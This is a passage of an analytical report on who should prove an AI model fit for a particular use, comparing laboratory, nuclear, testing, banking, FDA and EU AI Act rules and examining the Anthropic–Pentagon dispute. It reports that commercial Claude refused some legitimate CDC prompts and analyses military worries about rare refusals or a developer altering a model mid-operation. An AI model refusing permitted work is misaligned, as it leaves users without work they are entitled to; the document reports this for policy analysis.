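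Customers with enough staff may still believe what they want to believe. The FDA cites research showing that marketing influences what doctors prescribe, and that doctors often think an unapproved use has good evidence behind it when it doesn't. Keeping up with the literature relevant to primary care would take an estimated 627.5 hours a month, or about 21 hours a day. Armies also have reasons to hurry. Axios reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to adopt AI faster than America's adversaries, which makes a warning that would delay adoption unwelcome.

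Defenders of the customer can answer that hospitals have good reason to be careful because they can be sued. The survey offers some evidence of this caution: 40% of hospitals that ran all three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, compared with 61% of those that ran only one. But hospitals that ran none were the least likely to use it, at 28%, so the pattern may have more to do with money and staff than with caution.

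The customer has the least incentive to be careful when someone else suffers the harm. A patient can refuse a treatment if the doctor explains the risk, but a suspect can't opt out of a face-recognition search. Passengers on a civilian aircraft can't consent to an autonomous air-defence system that might mistake their plane for a drone, and foreign passengers can't vote against the government that deployed it. This is a reason not to give the customer unchecked authority, but it doesn't favour the developer, whom the passengers didn't choose either.

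## The case for rules and third parties

The terms that a developer and a customer agree on may do nothing to protect passengers, patients and suspects. A legislature or a professional body can protect them by requiring proof that a product is fit for its use. Most commonly, the developer has to prove that the product is fit for the use it states, and anyone who departs from that use has to prove that the product is fit for the new one.

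A rule that makes developers prove a model fit for its stated use, and customers prove it fit for any other use, discourages unsupported claims by both. A developer that advertises its model for diagnosis has to produce evidence about diagnosis. A hospital may still try something the developer never tested, but it needs more than its own enthusiasm to justify the use. The rule also tends to assign the proof to whoever can produce it most easily. The developer chose the stated use and can plan its tests around it, while a customer who departs from that use is often the only party that knows about the new one.

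The rule leaves open how much evidence is enough and who checks it. Other fields have settled these points very differently.

### Laboratories, reactors and exams

American clinical laboratories must follow a rule of this kind for every test they have introduced since April 2003. CustomsMobile's *Standard* reproduces the federal text as it stood in February 2026. Before a laboratory reports results from an unmodified test that the FDA has cleared or approved, it must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of reportable values. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. For instance, a laboratory with a new blood-sugar analyser tests samples with known values and repeats some to see whether the results agree.

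If the laboratory modifies the test, for example by running it on a type of specimen the manufacturer did not list, it can no longer rely on the manufacturer's figures. It must establish the test's performance itself, including how small an amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it. Under FindLaw's *Standard*, it must also establish any other characteristic the test requires, and document all of this work. The same duties apply if the manufacturer supplied no performance figures.

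An ordinary buyer therefore repeats a few of the maker's measurements, and only a buyer who changes something has to do the full testing expected of a maker. But the rule only covers measurement. A laboratory can show that its modified test measures a hormone accurately without showing that doctors should treat anyone based on the result. A hospital that applied the same rule to AI could show that a model ranks patients as a senior nurse would without finding out whether using the model improves patients' health.

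Nuclear operators often want to use an ordinary commercial part, such as a relay, for a safety job that its maker never claimed it could do. Under eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the part can be used this way after a process called dedication. The first step is to identify the part's critical characteristics, the features of design, material and performance that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will do the job. The purchaser or a third party then verifies them after delivery by inspection, test or analysis. Factory visits and the part's past record can supplement these checks. The operator, the manufacturer or a specialist firm can take charge of dedication, and whoever does must afterwards evaluate deviations, report defects and keep auditable records.

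Cost was part of the reason for allowing this. In a 1995 rulemaking notice, a petitioner argued that a looser definition of commercial parts would bring more reasonable prices and delivery times without making plants less safe. A rule that moves the burden of proof can therefore permit uses that a developer's veto would prevent.

An operator may not dedicate a part whose defects can be caught only by inspection during manufacture, because nobody can verify all its critical characteristics afterwards. This exclusion matters for AI because a language model acquires many of its flaws in training, which customers can't observe. Dedication also covers only the part delivered, and a developer that updates a hosted model has in effect replaced that part. A hospital could perhaps dedicate a frozen copy of a model for a narrow job, such as flagging doses above a fixed limit, because it could test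 that job thoroughly. It is hard to see how anyone would list the critical characteristics of a model that gives open-ended advice about any patient.

Educational and psychological testing has a similar norm without the force of law. Three American professional associations publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Under the 2014 edition, the developer of a test provides evidence for the uses it intends, and the user is ultimately responsible for judging that evidence in the setting where the test will be used. A user who wants to interpret scores in a way nobody has validated must justify it with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. For example, if a school district takes a reading test meant to find pupils who need help and uses it to decide which teachers to dismiss, the district, not the test's publisher, has to show that the scores measure the quality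 of teaching.

The *Standards* also state that if people are likely to use the scores in a way that nobody has evaluated, the developer should make this clear and caution them strongly. No inspector enforces the *Standards*, although American courts have consulted them in disputes about tests.

### What remains of the bank rule

US bank regulators used to expect the customer to prove that a model was fit even for the use the vendor intended. Their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, told banks to validate their own use of the models they bought and to get evidence from the vendor about how it had built and tested them. The Federal Reserve and the other two federal bank regulators jointly replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026.

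The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps much of the old approach. It calls validating vendor products important, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it, and acknowledges that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data. Under the guidance, a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use. In an emergency, a bank may use a model before validating it if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely.

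All of this is now advice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that failing to comply won't in itself lead to supervisory criticism, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the expectations for vendor models as now "streamlined". Regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers how to validate a conventional credit-scoring model that a bank buys, but not a chatbot. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to work out agentic AI for themselves.

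Regulators have since filled some of the gap. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners who inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. On November 4 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI in general.)

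The OCC's framework (2026) starts with what the bank permits the system to do and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more damage. A simple agent that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might write down before deployment, including what the system is not designed to do and when a person must review or suspend it. The law firm also notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. Banks probably still have reason to prepare answers on these points, since examiners will ask about them.

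### Approval before sale

Laboratories and nuclear operators mostly prove fitness themselves and keep the records for an inspector. A regulator can instead demand proof before anyone sells the product. Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission go through clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Both devices must have the same intended use, and no technical difference may raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires the maker to show more directly that they are safe and effective. A maker must return to the FDA before making a major change to a device's intended use.

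In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The authorisation covered the alert, and the specialist still had to look at the scan properly before making a diagnosis.

The FDA's check is independent, but it covers only the stated use. A doctor who departs from that use generally doesn't have to give the FDA any evidence, because section 396 protects the doctor's judgement. A laboratory that modifies a cleared test, by contrast, has to establish its performance first. The requirement for laboratories seems the better model for a hospital that switches on software for every patient. The FDA wanted more than the laboratories' own evidence, and in 2024 it issued a rule that would have brought tests designed by laboratories under its review. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in 2025.

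In Europe, private companies known as notified bodies do much of the checking of medical devices, and the makers choose and pay them. The system failed badly when the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or inspect without warning, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced inspections compulsory. A third party may add little assurance if it only reads the maker's paperwork and the maker can replace it.

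### The AI Act's division of duties

The EU's AI Act applies the rule about departures to listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, parts of policing and emergency triage. The rule also covers AI in some products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, the known circumstances in which the system could create risks, and the measures that let people oversee it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report how well the system performs for particular groups. Microsoft's disclosure of the age groups it had not heavily tested is the kind of information a customer should find there.

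Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider. A deployer that follows the instructions does not have to prove again that the system is fit for use. In this respect, the Act is less demanding of ordinary customers than the laboratory rule is.

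Under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case explicitly includes general-purpose systems. The customer then has to meet the provider's obligations, including the burden of proof.

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 require the original provider to give the new provider the technical documentation needed for the assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access for testing. This would answer much of the complaint that a customer can't prove anything about a model whose history it doesn't know. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk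 one.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The same amendments, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so without them it has to work out for itself what counts as accurate enough. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They had published one standard by then, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

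### A chatbot that ranks patients

Suppose that in January 2028 an emergency department in the EU subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot to draft letters. After a few months, nurses start pasting in patients' notes and asking it who should see a doctor first. Management likes the results and writes the practice into the department's procedures.

Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The developer sold a general assistant and the hospital changed its purpose, so Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital must assess and manage the risks, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight, show that the rankings are accurate enough, run a quality management system and register the system in an EU database. For triage, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to see the evidence before the hospital starts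 using the chatbot. If the software also counts as a medical device, EU device law may require review by a notified body. A separate law, the EU Product Liability Directive, partly covers who compensates a patient whom the chatbot ranked too low.

The hospital will want the developer's help, but Article 25 doesn't require the developer to give any if its terms rule out every high-risk use. A policy like Anthropic's, which allows medical recommendations if a qualified person reviews them, probably doesn't count as such a ban, so Anthropic might have to help. This means the developer whose terms sound most cautious may have the least duty to help the hospital. Another part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, though it exempts most open-source models.

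It is less clear what happens if management never writes anything down. A nurse who asks the chatbot to rank patients on one busy night has hardly changed its purpose on the hospital's behalf. If every shift does it for a year, the hospital can't plausibly say that it uses the chatbot only for letters, even though nobody decided to start a triage system. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines can't help a hospital that doesn't know what its nurses are doing, and the developer is unlikely to notice either.

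The hospital would face very different demands if the other rules covered its chatbot.

| Rule | Who would prove that the chatbot can rank patients | Who would check the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical laboratory rule | The hospital, which would establish every performance figure itself | Inspectors, afterwards |
| Nuclear dedication | The hospital, the developer or a specialist firm, if anyone can verify the critical characteristics | The regulator, from the records |
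| Testing *Standards* | The hospital, with a rationale and perhaps new evidence | Nobody in particular |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Nobody, because it excludes generative AI | Nobody |
| FDA clearance | A company that sells the chatbot for ranking patients | The FDA, before sale |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The hospital, as the new provider | The hospital, then possibly the authorities |

In most of these rows, the hospital has to prove that the chatbot is fit for use, and under the AI Act it also judges its own evidence. It wants the chatbot to pass because the department is short of nurses and the practice has already started. Moving the burden of proof to the customer doesn't remove this bias. An inspection afterwards helps only if an inspector comes and understands what the documents leave out.

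### Models without a single stated use

The approach assumes that a product has a stated use that a customer can depart from. Banks were already struggling with this assumption in spring 2026, when *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reported that they were racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots".

A developer that declares its model suitable for everything would have to prove that it is, which is impossible. If it declares the model unsuitable for any high-stakes work, every hospital that uses it for such work is departing from the stated use. The developer then has nothing to prove about medicine, although it can still sell to hospitals. Developers will therefore prefer the narrow statement. The AI Act gives them another reason to prefer it, because their exemption from helping a new provider depends on how they word the statement.

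Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system in a regulated product fulfils a safety function when its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The developer doesn't fully control this classification, because a system also counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger people, according to Steptoe.

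Regulators can limit this by considering how a company advertises its product, not just the small print, as both the AI Act and American device law allow. OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT for Healthcare has no medical purpose. The same reasoning doesn't work for an open-weight model, or for an ordinary subscription that a hospital bought to write letters.

A rule can require proof of fitness based on what the customer does with a model, so it matters less that the developer hasn't stated a use. The AI Act lists triage as high-risk whatever the developer intended. A commercial relay has no stated safety use either, and the nuclear operator gives it one by deciding where to install it. American laboratories must establish a test's performance if its maker provides no figures. In each case, the customer must supply the proof when the maker has made no claim.

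It is harder for a customer to prove that a language model is fit for use than that a relay is, because the buyer can measure nearly everything that matters about a relay but not about a language model. If a rule still puts the whole burden of proof on hospitals, careful ones may conclude that they can't use the model, while careless ones will fill in the forms and use it without adequate proof.

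A fairer rule would require the developer to disclose what only it knows, such as which groups it tested the model on and when it changes the model, even if its terms exclude high-risk use. The customer would still have to prove that the model is fit for the task. The amended Article 25 comes close to this, and the EU could get closer by denying the exemption to developers that knowingly sell to hospitals. Developers would object that they can't support every customer who ignores their terms, which is reasonable for a company that has stayed out of medicine but a weak objection from one with a hospital sales team.

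### The cost to small customers

Proving that a model is safe costs roughly the same for a small hospital as for a large one. Suppose it costs €300,000 to show that a chatbot can rank emergency patients safely. A hospital with 150,000 emergency visits a year would pay €2 a visit in the first year, and one with 15,000 visits would pay €20. Both might have to pay again when the developer changes the model. If ten small hospitals split the cost of the general proof and each spent €20,000 on checking it locally, each would pay €50,000, or about €3.30 a visit.

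Nuclear operators can divide the work this way, since a specialist firm can dedicate a part and sell it to several plants. For AI, the obvious candidate is an integrator that builds a triage product on a general model, proves once, as the provider, that it is fit for use, and leaves each hospital with a deployer's duties. Small hospitals would then mostly buy narrow products instead of adapting general models. This would make them safer on average, but it would rule out some clever local uses like Penda's and leave hospitals dependent on a few suppliers who could charge a lot.

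The other way to help small customers is to require less of them. The new bank guidance is mainly for large banks, and the OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks need not validate their models every year. This can be sensible if a small bank uses a few simple models. But if a model's error leads a small bank to refuse someone a loan, that person is harmed as much as they would be at a large bank.

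In its 2026 regulation, the EU admits that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. It extends concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger firms, those with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These firms get simpler documentation and special consideration when authorities set penalties. Public hospitals probably won't benefit much, because the EU's usual definition of a small enterprise excludes most organisations that public authorities control.

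Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real", since they mainly gave Brussels more time. The delay does little for a small hospital, which will need the same proof in December 2027 that it would have needed in 2026. If it can't afford the proof and no supplier offers a product that has been through the process, it won't be allowed to use the chatbot to rank patients. When the hospital is short-staffed and the waiting room is full, someone may well use it anyway.

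## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, disagreed about what the Claude models were fit to do. They argued mostly about the wording of a contract. Anthropic refused to accept the Pentagon's wording, and the two sides went to court over the government's response to that refusal.

### The terms before the dispute

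US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy rules out certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". "Not ready" is the stronger claim, because it means Claude would do the job badly, while Claude might still do well at a job it wasn't developed for.

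Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Claude could fight autonomously by identifying a military target, determining that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launching the strike.

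At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. During talks that autumn about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

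On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every department contract for AI services. In a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts.

### What an "any lawful use" clause does

An "any lawful use" clause lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. This helps an organisation with many suppliers, because its staff don't have to check each supplier's policy before they start a job. But a model can be unfit for a lawful use. For example, an intelligence officer may lawfully ask a model to translate an intercepted message from a language it handles badly. Under the clause, the developer can advise that its model isn't ready for that job, but the customer decides whether to follow the advice.

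The clause also gives people no more protection than the law does. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If Parnell was right, Anthropic's two restrictions would not have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do.

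Anthropic had reasons not to rely on Parnell's statement. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so some of what it meant by mass surveillance might be legal. Parnell's wording on weapons could also cover fewer weapons than Anthropic's, because a person who only switches a weapon on is in some sense involved. And a spokesman's statement of what the department wants doesn't bind the next secretary. The Pentagon, in turn, had a reason to refuse even limits it expected to respect, because accepting them would concede that a supplier may set limits on lawful operations.

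### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave the Pentagon two kinds of reasons, often together. One kind drew on its knowledge as Claude's developer, though the Pentagon had asked it to defer. In emails to Michael between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company didn't believe Claude was safe for either use, based on the model's training and testing. The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and weren't meant to second-guess the military's expertise in running operations.

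The other reasons were moral and legal. Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values" and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Anthropic told the court that removing the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, so improving the model enough would resolve much of it. Reliability was a smaller part of its objection to mass surveillance. Anthropic did say that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But a Claude that collected exactly what officials asked for would make mass surveillance more effective, so most of the objection would remain.

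Anthropic's knowledge of its model gives it some authority on weapons but not on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, where it can claim only a seller's freedom to refuse. Giving both reasons at once also made the technical objection easier to doubt. An official who hears "it isn't ready" and "it's against our values" from the same company may suspect that it raised the technical objection to support the moral one.

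Anthropic's willingness to risk large financial losses suggests that it was sincere. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company presented evidence of potential contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But this willingness doesn't show which concern was behind the refusal, because Anthropic might have accepted the same losses even if it thought the model would work perfectly.

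### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that neither side disputes, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and never called the company's models unsafe or insecure. He objected to the company's position. He told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later he wrote publicly that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

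These claims are about authority. Hegseth's view was that the decision belonged to the government whichever side was right about the model, so he did not need to defend Claude's reliability as an autonomous weapon, and he did not do so in these claims.

Michael made a more practical argument. In a memorandum dated March 2, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and accused the company of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this accusation to a meeting on December 4, where he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

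If Michael's account is accurate, that was a bad offer, because a missile defence can't depend on reaching a company by telephone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

A second episode worried the Pentagon more. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic put into the court record. According to these reports, Anthropic had told Palantir, a defence contractor, that it was concerned about the part Claude had played in the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin noted that the government's record didn't show whether the executive involved had asked about Claude's competence,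 the operation's legality or something else. Neither side disputes that Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

A customer may well want its supplier to ask whether the product can do the job. But to people running a military operation, that question can look much like the start of a refusal. The contract apparently gave Anthropic and the Pentagon no agreed way to distinguish such a question from a refusal.

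### The ultimatum and the designations

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger and as essential to national security.

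Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

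The Pentagon could have bought another model. Amodei had offered several times to help it move off Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reported in that deal as "safety theater". Whatever the deal's merits, Anthropic's refusal deprived the military of one company's product and didn't oblige it to give up either of the uses that Anthropic objected to.

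### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge it under each one in a different court. The results conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on buying national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
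| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Acting before hearing Anthropic | Violated due process | Lawful, because the matter was urgent and Anthropic could respond afterwards |

Lin found the government's case very weak. It had dropped its suggestion that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials didn't trust the company, largely because it had criticised them in the press. Lin held that neither the Constitution nor section 3252 allows the government to punish a company for that. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer, who sided with the Pentagon, agreed that invoking national security can't end judicial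 review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read neither word as requiring a bad motive, so the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's free-speech reasoning, which relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

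The majority also held that Hegseth did not have to look for a milder measure. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, he could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude". Judging whether a model is fit for a particular use requires something like that inquiry, but the court held only that the law let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without one.

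Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic did not fall within the 2018 law's definition of a risk. Clearinghouse's summary wrongly has her arguing that it did. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, quotes her at length. She argued that Congress wrote the law against "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought it didn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Because she found that the law didn't authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide the free-speech claim.

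Henderson's reading seems more natural. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a company that states its terms before the customer signs is hardly manipulating anything. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests it wanted a broader rule. But that change has more to do with who can pose a risk than with what they must do to pose one.

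The reading matters to every developer that sells to the US government. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That company would have a strong reason not to state in a contract that its model is not ready for a use, even when its own tests support the warning. Still, excluding a supplier is different from compelling it, and Anthropic remains free to sell Claude to other customers on its own terms.

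On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

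### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The two courts described Anthropic's restrictions differently. The Northern District of California found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means, read the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit emphasised that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users.

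Both descriptions can be accurate, because they concern different restrictions. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and to follow a set of general principles. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms. If the Pentagon had broken them, it would have breached the contract, but Anthropic had no technical means of stopping it and might never have found out.

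The one refusal that Lin examined also had little to do with the military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or even careless. Claude was unfit for a legitimate use because its safeguards were made for the general public, and the agency had to discover this by using it.

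The appeals court also considered later versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each one in training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it must eventually accept a new model that may behave differently. By Lin's account, Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every replacement before approving it for operations. This partly addresses the problem, because they could reject a version that refused military work and keep the old one for a while.

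Testing would easily catch a blanket refusal but could miss a rare one. If a new version refused one relevant request in 2,000, a trial of 1,000 such requests would have about a 61% chance of finding no refusals. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to worry about refusals that testing might miss. But the same trial could also miss equally rare mistakes, such as Claude taking an airliner for a bomber.

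### The reliability claim that nobody tested

Neither court decided whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. When Lin first blocked the section 3252 designation in March, she opened her order with Anthropic's claim that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in such weapons and wrote that the case "touches on an important public debate" (full text in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). But the legal issues were free speech, fair procedure, the meaning of two statutes and the quality of the government's reasons for the label. A judge could resolve these without knowing how often Claude misidentifies a target. In the August order, Lin recorded the reliability claim as Anthropic's belief.

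The negotiations didn't test it either, as far as Lin's account shows. Amodei cited the company's training and testing, but the order includes no error rate and no standard that Claude would have to meet. Hegseth called the concerns understandable and repeated his demand. The Pentagon already had a nearly suitable method. Its evaluators gave each new Claude model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared the answers with human ones. Lin mentions no trial of Claude in an autonomous weapon when describing this work.

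The Pentagon's supporters relied on Claude's unpredictability too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas observed that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They meant this to support excluding Claude from military systems, but it is at least as good a reason not to let Claude fire weapons by itself. The Pentagon could reply that a person can catch an unpredictable model's errors, but that would concede Anthropic's point about weapons that operate without a person overseeing them.

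A test would have had to start with a narrower claim than one about "lethal autonomous warfare", which includes both a drone that hunts individuals in a city and an interceptor that fires at missiles over open sea. In the city, the alternative to Claude might be a trained soldier who can wait. In Michael's scenario, with 90 seconds to respond to a hypersonic missile, the alternative might be no defence at all, so a much less reliable system could be worth using. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since by Michael's account it offered an exception for that scenario. If so, the two sides disagreed less about fitness than about who had the right to judge it, and a shared trial of a few specific uses might have settled more than either lawsuit did.

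The developer's and the customer's arguments both depend on several questions that the lawsuits left open. Hospitals, police forces and courts that hear injury cases provide better evidence on those questions.

- Who knows more about how a model will perform at a particular job? Anthropic had seen Claude in training and testing, while the Pentagon had operations that Anthropic couldn't observe.
- Do customers heed a developer's warnings? The Pentagon answered this one with an ultimatum, although it also denied wanting weapons that act without people.
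- Who bears the loss when a use goes wrong? In refusing to suspend the designation in April, the D.C. Circuit weighed the military's needs against financial harm to "a single private company". A mistaken strike would mostly harm people who had no part in the contract.
- Can a developer or a customer prove that a model is fit or unfit for a use, and can the other dispute the proof before anyone is hurt? Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts for three months without, so far as the August order shows, agreeing on a test.

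## What developers know, what customers know, and what model cards pass on

Nobody in the Anthropic dispute established who knew more about how Claude would perform at a particular job. In a more ordinary case, both the seller and the buyer lacked the most important information about the model. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 centre in Ohio that began using machine translation for emergency text messages. A software company sold the centre a service for 55 languages, built on Microsoft's Azure platform. The centre's staff said that Microsoft gives no access to the model or its training data, and the software company had given them no evaluation results.

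In September 2025, two people from a local refugee organisation tried the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The software handles only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It reads Nepali only in Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters, and the man who tested it wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

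One visit and two languages can't give an error rate, but the visit does show how the relevant knowledge was scattered.

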